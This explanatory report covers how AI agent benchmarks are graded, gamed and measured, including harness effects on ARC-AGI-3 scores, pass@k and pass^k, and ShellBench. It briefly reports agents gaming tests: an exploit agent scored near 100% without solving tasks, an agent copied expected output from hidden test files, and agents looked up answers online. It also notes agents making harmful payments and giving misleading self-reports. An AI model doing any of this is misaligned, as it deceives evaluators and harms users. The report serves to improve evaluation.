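An agent exploits the grader when it uses a flaw in the test to pass without doing the task. According to Buntz (2026) in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight well-known agent benchmarks in April 2026 with an agent built to exploit their graders. It scored 100% on six, about 98% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, because the developers had left the tests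 where the agent could access them.

These results prove that an agent can exploit the benchmarks if somebody builds it to do so, but not that the models on the public leaderboards did. For example, the GPT-4o agent that scored 35% on τ-bench's airline tasks evidently wasn't exploiting the flaw there, because a program could score 38% by doing nothing.

Evidence that a model exploited a test has to come from its own runs. Jain describes an agent that got hold of hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code. Zhu and colleagues found a milder case in CVE-Bench, in which agents attack deliberately vulnerable websites. Agents passed one type of attack so consistently that the researchers suspected a mistake, and they found a shortcut in the setup. When they closed it, success rates fell by 10%. The agents had received credit they hadn't earned, but nothing suggests that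 they meant to deceive anyone.

An evaluator can test a benchmark for possible exploits by running an agent that does nothing, or one that gives random answers, and checking that it scores close to zero. Keeping the grader on a separate machine from the agent prevents many exploits. Finding out whether a particular model used one requires reading the records of its successful runs. An AI auditor makes this practical for hundreds of runs, but people should first check its verdicts on a sample. Outsiders can't do this when a leaderboard publishes only percentages.

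### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned these lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It rests on two conditions, which they state as equivalences:

has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ gets the passing mark

A shortcut lets an agent do the task without the ability, and an impossible task stops an agent that has it. A faulty grader breaks the connection between doing the task and getting the mark. The checklist has dozens of items, which an evaluator can work through in this order:

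1. Check the tools. The instructions should state which software versions the agent has. Online services should stay available, and if one goes down the evaluator should stop the run and tell users why.
2. Check the machine. Clear out whatever the previous task left behind, keep the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freeze the whole setup at release.
3. Check the tasks. Verify the answer keys, run a reference solution, and investigate odd results in trial runs. Easy tasks that every agent fails may be impossible. If agents succeed only on the hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.
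4. Check the grader. People should review code tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A database check should accept every legitimate result and notice changes the agent had no reason to make. A text comparison should allow for different wording and give no credit for listing every possible answer. An AI grader's marks need comparing with human ones.
5. Check what the developers publish. They should release the tasks and the harness, say how they keep answers out of training data, and report margins of error, known faults and the scores of suitable comparison systems.

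The group applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten in their reporting. Eight were published without acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

The checklist is better for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks, because each item counts for one point however serious the omission. SWE-Lancer's failure to protect its tests, for example, was enough by itself to make a perfect score meaningless. Meeting an item also doesn't guarantee correct scoring. The AOS-Bench task with 50 false zeros had a working reference solution, as the third step requires.

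Developers have started to apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science, goes through all three parts. A separate agent calculates every score on data that the working agent can't see, and an auditing agent, tested against human judgement, reads each run for signs of gaming. The benchmark's main gap, by its own account, is that it has no human researcher's score for comparison. This is a self-assessment, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check. Someone with only a press release can still see whether it gives the score of an agent that does nothing and says whether the tested agent had internet access.

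### When a correction raises the score

Fixing a benchmark's faults has sometimes raised scores, as it did on FrontierMath and τ-bench's airline tasks, which supports the view that benchmarks understate ability. The table compares the τ-bench repairs with Cursor's results with the lookup routes closed.

| Change to the test | Model | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline tasks repaired | GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | Cuadron and colleagues |
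| τ-bench airline tasks repaired | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| τ-bench airline tasks repaired | Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | Cuadron and colleagues |
| Lookup closed, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | Jain |
| Lookup closed, SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | Jain |
| Lookup closed, SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | Jain |

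The reply is right about faulty grading, at least for these benchmarks. A broken task barely lowers a weak model's score, because the model would probably have failed anyway, but it denies a strong model a pass it earned. Qwen3-Thinking gained 9 points from the τ-bench repairs and GPT-5 gained 34. Such faults can therefore hide progress among the best models. Princeton's page *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the faulty airline tasks, lists a top score of 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50 tasks. The two scores may belong to different agents, though, and the 26 remaining tasks may be easier.

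The way evaluators look for faults also favours higher scores. They usually start with the tasks that strong models fail, because those look suspicious, and fixing an overly strict test there can only raise scores. Few people check the passes as carefully. When Zhu and colleagues checked passes in KernelBench, a test of programs for graphics chips, they found that it had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

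The reply also doesn't cover leaks. Closing the lookup routes lowered nearly every score Jain reports, and the newer Claude models' scores fell more than the older one's. Leaked answers can therefore overstate progress among the same strong models for which faulty tests understate it, and one benchmark can have both problems.

On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% with the lookup routes closed, but about 24% of the tasks have faults that can cause a correct repair to fail. If the model failed all the faulty tasks, it solved about 96% of the sound ones (73 out of every 76). If it somehow passed them all, it solved about 64% (49 out of 76). Weak tests, which pass incomplete repairs, would lower both figures. Per-task results showing which faulty tasks the model passed would narrow the range, as would a rerun on the sound tasks alone.

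## Separate the model from the software and budget around it

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower when Cursor limited what the agent could access. Other parts of the set-up can change a score as much, even when the grader is sound and no answers have leaked. A score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget, which is the reasoning, money and attempts that the evaluator allows. Two scores show which model is better only if the harness and the budget match. This is unusually easy to see on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize has run several models on it with two harnesses.

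### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves and seeing how the grid changes. Nothing in a game happens by chance. Anyone can play 25 of the games, and ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for its official scores.

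An agent's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few moves it needs as well as on whether it finishes, so finishing every game is not enough for 100%. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. An agent that wanders and guesses loses much of its credit, according to Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models*. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48% on the public games.

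At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the April revision of ARC Prize's paper it was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. All these runs used ARC Prize's Standard harness. ARC Prize published the 99.9% on the same day as Astra's 62.7%, but that score came from a different harness, called the Provider Adapter.

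### One model, two harnesses

The Standard harness lets the model keep the notes it writes for itself. When OpenAI examined the harness in July, it was discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it grows too long, a technique called compaction.

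Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that a yellow switch turns a bridge, and plans its next six moves. With the Provider Adapter, it carries on with the plan. With the Standard harness, it can see on the eleventh move that it pressed the switch, but unless it wrote down its reason, it has to work out the game again.

When OpenAI turned on both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But ARC Prize confirmed in its own runs of Astra in September that the effect is large, and now reports results from both harnesses.

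ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, or about $342 a game compared with $475 over the semi-private set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses.

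### Did the harness do the work?

The 99.9% may overstate the model's capability because the harness contributed to the score. Harnesses can raise scores a lot. ARC Prize built one with human knowledge of the games written into it, and ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists it at 95.3%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scores 30.2%, completed every level in the company's own harness. Comparing those two scores probably exaggerates the gain, because Strands Agents reported its own score and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, outsiders' results on ARC-AGI-3 come from the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on those games than on the semi-private ones.

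The Provider Adapter is a different kind of help because it has no knowledge of the games and only keeps the model from losing its own reasoning. Extra memory doesn't make a weak model strong, either. In May, ARC Prize tested the agent harness OpenClaw with memory and tools for running code, and it scored 5.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with its reasoning retained. Astra made far better use of the same help, which suggests that its score with the Standard harness understated the ability it already had.

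The other reading judges the whole system, because that is what customers buy. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and offers them to any developer. On this view, the 99.9% is what people actually get. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. That objection is weaker now that ARC Prize has run Google's models with an equivalent. ARC Prize has a better objection, that a future AGI should also manage under the plain conditions.

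Both figures are real, but they suit different decisions. Someone choosing between finished products should look at the higher one. A developer who plans to put Astra inside software that discards its reasoning should expect something closer to the lower one, and would do best to test it in that software. Judging how much the model itself improved requires keeping the harness the same, which means comparing 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 62.7% for Astra. Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared 7.8% with 99.9% instead. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points came with the new model and 37 with the new harness. The 55-point gain still took only eight weeks.

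### Later results reverse the ranking

By late November, the best scores on ARC Prize's results page were 100% for GPT-6.2 and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The page doesn't name the harness, and it lists Opus 5's 30.2%, from the Standard harness, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%. That suggests a 70-point gap between models released six weeks apart. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). A fairer comparison is with Astra at high effort in the Standard harness, which scored 54.8%, about 25 points above Opus 5.

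Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives separate figures for each harness from the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points | Faisal; ARC Prize |
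| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points | Faisal |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from the unlabelled results page and was almost certainly measured with the adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by two points with the adapter and trails it by eleven without it. A buyer who saw only one column could pick either model, depending on which column it was.

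With the adapter, all four models are within three points of one another, so the test no longer separates them. They are 31 points apart with the Standard harness, which is therefore still useful for ranking models, although it understates what they can do in the software their makers supply. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

### The same problem on coding benchmarks

Epoch AI ran the models GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified with three harnesses each. Scores ranged from about 55% to 72%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best score rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. A new model with a lead that size may not be better than the old one if the two ran in different harnesses.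 However, on another agent benchmark, ShellBench, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

Epoch AI also found large differences among companies that run the same open model on their own machines and sell access to it. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about 80% on a set of difficult science questions through some of these companies and under 40% through others. Some cut answers short, returned empty ones or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Epoch AI found that companies tend to serve new models worse than established ones, so these errors are most likely in the first days after a release, when most people are reading the scores. Readers could easily blame the model for the lower scores.

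### Nine models under one set of rules

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences by building one system to launch agents, record every call to a model and add up the cost. The group, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan from the reliability study, did 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

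Including cost changed some comparisons. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

More surprisingly, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, but they varied effort for only three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025. For the two Claude models, "high" effort meant just 4,096 reasoning tokens. Newer models mostly gain from more effort. Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum, and Astra's score in the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 rose at every step from low to maximum.

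But Astra scored 35.2% there with no reasoning, about twice its 17.5% at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the Standard harness keeps. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that the highest reasoning setting will give the highest score.

Kapoor and colleagues then used a language model to help read the logs from four of the benchmarks. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and looked up the answers. Others had booked flights with the wrong credit card, which would be a serious failure in a real product. The group also found the leaked examples in the τ-bench harness by reading the logs, after it had paid for the runs.

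Other problems made agents look worse than they were. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even though it had found the right information, which lowered its accuracy. The group also warns that a harness can fail without an error message, so a software fault can look like the model's mistake.

### What an evaluator should fix and publish

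An evaluator should settle five choices before the first run and publish them with the score.

1. Name the harness and its version, and say what it keeps between steps. For an open model, name the company that serves it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a given name without notice.
2. State the effort level of every model. The labels differ between companies, and OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its levels allow. TNW reports that OpenAI at one point raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%, using a level that customers can't buy.
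3. Set a spending limit and say what happens when a run reaches it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that Opus 4.8 went over the $10,000 testing limit, after which ARC Prize announced a cap for each game. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that any tasks a model doesn't finish count as wrong, so holding Astra to the old limit could have cut its score sharply.
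4. Fix the number of attempts and publish all of them. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six runs at different effort levels, and at maximum effort it scored 98.6%. The difference is small here because every run was close to 100%. In the Standard harness, the best of the six was 45 points above the worst.
5. List the tools. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, it built its own programs for solving mazes and predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of the model and its software.

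OpenAI's launch claims for GPT-6.2 Astra show how to apply the list. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting, while Fable 5.2 was at maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covered only 113 because the leaderboard left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

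The nine missing tasks are 7.4% of the test. If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on the other 113, full marks on all nine would raise its average to 53.7%, which is not enough to close the gap. The claim about cost is less certain. A model can cost far more at its maximum setting than one level down and score only a point or two higher, so a fair price comparison would also need Fable 5.2's results at its cheaper settings.

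## Run the same task many times

An agent can do a task well once and badly the next time, even when the evaluator keeps the harness, effort level and budget the same. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, reports that one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1 over several attempts from the same starting state.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each set-up, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst overall scores for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Half the runs used a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness from the choice of each token. Their scores still varied, partly because servers round numbers and group requests differently at different times. Two runs on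 the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the difference grew as the model built on what it had already written. If a developer ran each model only once, an announced gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

An agent's results on individual tasks vary more from run to run than its average score does. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that an early coding agent built on GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of a set of coding tasks in each of six runs, and 32.7% of them at least once across all six.

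### Three ways to count success

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and one run has no influence on the next. Three measures describe what happens when it tries k times:

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k runs does, and pass^k the chance that all of them do. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. For a task with a pass@1 of 80%, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%. Code-generation researchers adopted pass@k because they could use unit tests to pick out a working program. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where every conversation has to go right.

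Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate these figures from n runs, of which c succeeded. They take every possible group of k runs and count the groups with at least one success, or with nothing but successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent succeeding in eight runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. Pass@8 is 100%, because any eight runs include a success. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 16.8%. The formula is right on average over many tasks, but on one task with ten runs, one more success would raise the result from 2.2% to 20%.

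The average score can't predict pass^k, because pass^k depends on how success is spread over the tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks in single runs, but 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have succeeded eight times in a row only 1.9% of the time, so GPT-4o must have passed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

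Outcome consistency measures how predictable an agent's results are. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's pass rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0 if it passes half the time, and 0.64 if it passes nine times in ten. The formula rescales the chance that two runs agree, p² + (1 − p)², to run from 0 to 1. An agent that fails every run of every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the pass rate.

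### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the fullest recent experiment of this kind, tested agents on everyday errands. The team grouped about 10.5 million real requests to personal assistants by similarity. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote scenarios for the common groups, and developers turned these into 100 tasks, which four other people reviewed. The typical task has a request of about 43 words and a folder of 188 files, some of them out of date. One task asks for a restaurant that everyone at a dinner can reach, afford and eat at. An old web page lists a bistro as open, but according to a newer email, a private party has booked it.

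Code tests grade ten of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol grades the other 90 against a list of yes-or-no criteria, usually seven or eight per task. In total, 340 criteria concern correctness and 381 concern safety, such as keeping a private note out of a reply. A run that misses even one criterion fails.

Between 7 and 20 November 2026, the group ran 12 models in five harnesses at three effort levels, repeating each combination three times per task. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness pairings and 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra came first at 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna came last at 18.8%. A run with Sol cost an estimated $0.19, compared with $1.10 for Astra.

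Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, Koc and colleagues attributed 95.7% of the variation in pass rates to the model, 0.36% to the harness, and the remaining 4.0% to particular pairings of the two and to chance. The model's share is so high largely because the 11 include weak models. Among the five best, the model explained 65.6% and the harness 16.5%. The harness matters more when choosing between the top three, because their pass rates are only 1.1 points apart. Astra's alone ranged from 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in a harness called Pi. Its pass^3 varied even more, from 37.7% in Claude Code to 54.7% in Codex.

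Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of all runs. The rate was 9.4% for Astra, 9.7% for Sol, 12.2% for Fable 5.2, and 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the worst. On a task about freight bills, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of runs. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion.

### Three runs of GPT-6 Astra

Astra's pass@1 was 62.5%, its pass@3 75.1% and its pass^3 48.8%. These figures come from 1,500 combinations of task, harness and effort level, with three runs each. The table compares them with an imaginary agent that has a 62.5% chance of passing each task.

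| Result of three runs | GPT-6 Astra | Imaginary agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 48.8% | 24.4% |
| One or two pass | 26.3% | 70.3% |
| None passes | 24.9% | 5.3% |

Astra is much more predictable than its average suggests. All three runs agreed in 73.7% of cases, and each of those cases has an outcome consistency of 1. In the other 26.3%, the agent passed one or two of the three runs, and either result gives a consistency of 1/9. The average is 0.737 + 0.263 × 1/9, or about 0.77.

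That figure is too high, because three runs agree by chance fairly often. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would score 0.33 on average when measured this way, although its true consistency is 0. Correcting for this lowers Astra's score to about 0.65, still far above the imaginary agent's true value of 0.06.

Users can probably leave Astra unattended on the 48.8% of tasks it passed all three times. This isn't certain, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task passes three times in a row about half the time. On the 26.3% it passed only sometimes, another try may well work, provided the user can recognise a good result. On the 24.9% it never passed, another try mostly wastes money, and the user would do better to switch models, supply missing information or do the job herself.

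She doesn't know in advance which kind of job she has, but she can learn a lot by checking one run. On these figures, a second run succeeds about 86% of the time if the first succeeded and about 23% of the time if it failed.

Three runs is a small sample, but a study with 20 runs per task found similar results for Astra. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 business tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The table shows how many tasks each model passed in none, some or all of the 20 runs.

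| Model | pass@1 | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

Astra and Kimi K3, an open model, have almost the same average, but Astra is much more consistent from run to run. Astra passed 46% of the tasks every time and 29% never, while Kimi passed 13% every time and only 6% never. Astra's shares are close to those on ShellBench, although the tasks, harness and grading are different. *CausalDS* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, also found Astra consistent over ten attempts at yes-or-no questions. Its pass@k and pass^k stayed close together, while those of two other models moved far apart. Astra was much less consistent when it had to give a range of values.

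An agent can fail a task on every run because of its own limits or because the test is faulty. On Thinkingbox, the cause was mostly the agent. Kimi failed every run on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed, at least once, 116 or more of the 147 tasks that Astra never passed. On Terminal-Bench, some failures came from faulty tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that agents passed one programming task in 5% of runs before its maintainers repaired it and in 80% afterwards.

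### How far to trust ShellBench

All-or-nothing grading made agents look worse on the dinner task. Of 531 runs, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note did not name all the files behind the decision. The request asked for those files, so the criterion was fair, but 98% of runs would have satisfied a user who only wanted somewhere to eat. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without such criteria, Astra rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a weaker model, rose from 35.4% to 51.7%, so part of the gap between strong and weak models came from how carefully they cited their sources.

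The judge, Sol, is another source of error. Human annotators marked a sample of 278 individual criteria without seeing Sol's verdicts, and Sol agreed with them on 250 (89.9%). They confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails, which suggests that it was too strict more often than too lenient. The test doesn't show how often Sol gets a whole task right, which is harder when one wrong verdict can fail the run. Sol also competed in the benchmark, so it marked its own work.

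Inconsistent grading can make an agent look less consistent than it is. Koc and colleagues had the judge grade the same 40 pieces of work several times, and its verdict on six of them switched between pass and fail. Some of the variation in Astra's results probably comes from the judge, so Astra's true consistency may be higher than 0.65.

The safety figures partly measure completeness. Among the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the criterion agents failed most often requires a plan to cover a child's school pickup. 79.5% of runs failed it, and an answer that never mentions the pickup counts as a failure. Koc and colleagues judge that an omission is enough to fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group. A run that produces no files also fails. In the human check, annotators confirmed only ten of the judge's 17 safety fails. The 15.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how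 often agents do harm, although a wrong payment is clearly harmful.

Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the five harnesses. OpenClaw came first with an average of 45.23%, 0.01 points ahead of Pi. Without the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information, it fell to fourth and Codex rose from fourth to first. The group published this result itself, and the differences are too small to guide a choice between those two.

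The number of tasks in a benchmark also limits precision. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. The standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, was 2.5 points when they treated the 400 results as independent and 7.3 points when they accounted for there being only 20 different tasks. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of how an agent does on the benchmark's tasks, but extra tasks are needed to estimate how it would do on others.

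### When one success in three is enough

Pass@3 is the right measure when failed runs are easy to detect and do no damage. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) used Qwen3.8-Max to collect successful runs for training a model, giving it three attempts at each task and checking every attempt with a program. Qwen3.8-Max solved 838 tasks (27.9%) at least once, but only 129 of those all three times. This inconsistency hardly mattered, because the program discarded the failures and left 1,422 successful runs to train on.

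Running a task several times costs more when a person has to check each result. Suppose a user gives Astra up to three tries at a job and stops at the first good result. On ShellBench's figures, she needs 1.66 tries on average, pays about $1.83 for them, and still has nothing usable a quarter of the time. If a check takes 30 seconds, she spends less than a minute checking per job. If it takes ten minutes, she spends about 17, and the price difference between Astra and Sol hardly matters because her time costs far more than either. Checking time is also a good reason for the dinner task to require sources. A note that names the booking email and the receipts takes a moment to check, while one that names only the restaurant leaves the reader to search 180 files.

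Retries can be dangerous when the check on results is poor. Suppose a check accepts one bad result in ten. If the agent always gets the job wrong, three tries give a 27% chance that the user accepts a bad result. The agent's own report is a particularly poor check. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs on Thinkingbox ended cleanly after the agent had made valid changes to the records, but not the changes the task required.

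Pass^k is the right measure when nobody will check the result or a mistake can't be undone, as with a payment or an email to a customer. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), which tests agents for running industrial equipment, adopts it because operators need the same behaviour every time and can't keep retrying. But its default results use k = 1, which makes pass^k the same as pass@1. Pass@k can suit some of these jobs if the agent works on a copy, which a person or program checks before anything real changes.

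Which model to buy can depend on the measure used. With a reliable automatic check and up to 20 tries, Kimi K3 would complete 94% of the Thinkingbox tasks and Astra 71%. Without a check, Astra is the better choice for the tasks it has already shown it can complete repeatedly.

Proving that an agent succeeds every time takes far more runs than any of these studies used. An agent with an 86% success rate has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 20 times in a row. Rabanser and colleagues ask for a success rate of at least 99.9% from agents that work alone where mistakes are serious. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

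Developers can narrow the gap between solving a task once and solving it repeatedly. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes an agent for AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. An early version passed 83.2% of runs. After changes aimed at reliability, the agent passed 98.0% of runs. It solved every task at least once in three runs and 94.0% of tasks all three times. The comparison is rough because the two versions faced different variants of the tasks. The developers also tested their own system.

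Training can have the same effect. Milletarì and Kundu tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on the Thinkingbox tasks before and after further training by trial and error. Its pass rate on banking support rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs (pass@20) barely changed across the whole benchmark. The model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already do. On 28 of the 104 banking tasks, it passed less often than before.

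## Change the wording, the details and the difficulty

Running a task 20 times sends the agent the same words each time, but customers word the same request differently. One reports that her blender arrived broken and asks for a refund. Another says that his turned up in pieces and he wants his money back. To find out whether an agent can handle both, an evaluator keeps the underlying task fixed and changes the wording, names, numbers or irrelevant details. She can also add steps. She then compares the pass rates on the original and new versions. Researchers have tested agents by paraphrasing requests and making tools fail, but the best-known experiments of this kind used single questions and puzzles.

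An agent's results vary between runs even when the request stays the same, which complicates the comparison. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, and rewording makes no difference to it. If the evaluator runs each version once, about 16 tasks will pass in the original wording and fail in the new one (0.8 × 0.2), and about 16 will do the opposite. If she reports only the first 16, the agent will appear to have a weakness that doesn't exist. The difference between the two counts estimates the effect of rewording, and running each version several times makes that estimate more precise.

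A real drop in score can have several causes. The model may have seen the original question in training and remembered the answer, or the new version may be harder for anyone. The cause hardly matters to a customer whose refund didn't arrive, but it matters a great deal to someone who concludes from the drop that the model can't reason, because people who understand arithmetic also make more mistakes on longer sums.

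### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Models scored well on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but its 1,319 test questions were public and could have leaked into their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, mostly small open ones but also OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

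For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers lowered scores more. The researchers, most of whom worked at Apple, suggested that some test questions had leaked into training data. The original numbers might also have been easier, although the researchers kept the new ones in a similar range and checked that the models could handle the arithmetic. The 21 results are not independent because every model answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happened to be easy, every model benefited.

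The scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to another, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores across 50 such sets would typically range over about 18 points by luck alone. So the spread, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning, adds little information to the average, except that the models' mistakes were not confined to the same few templates.

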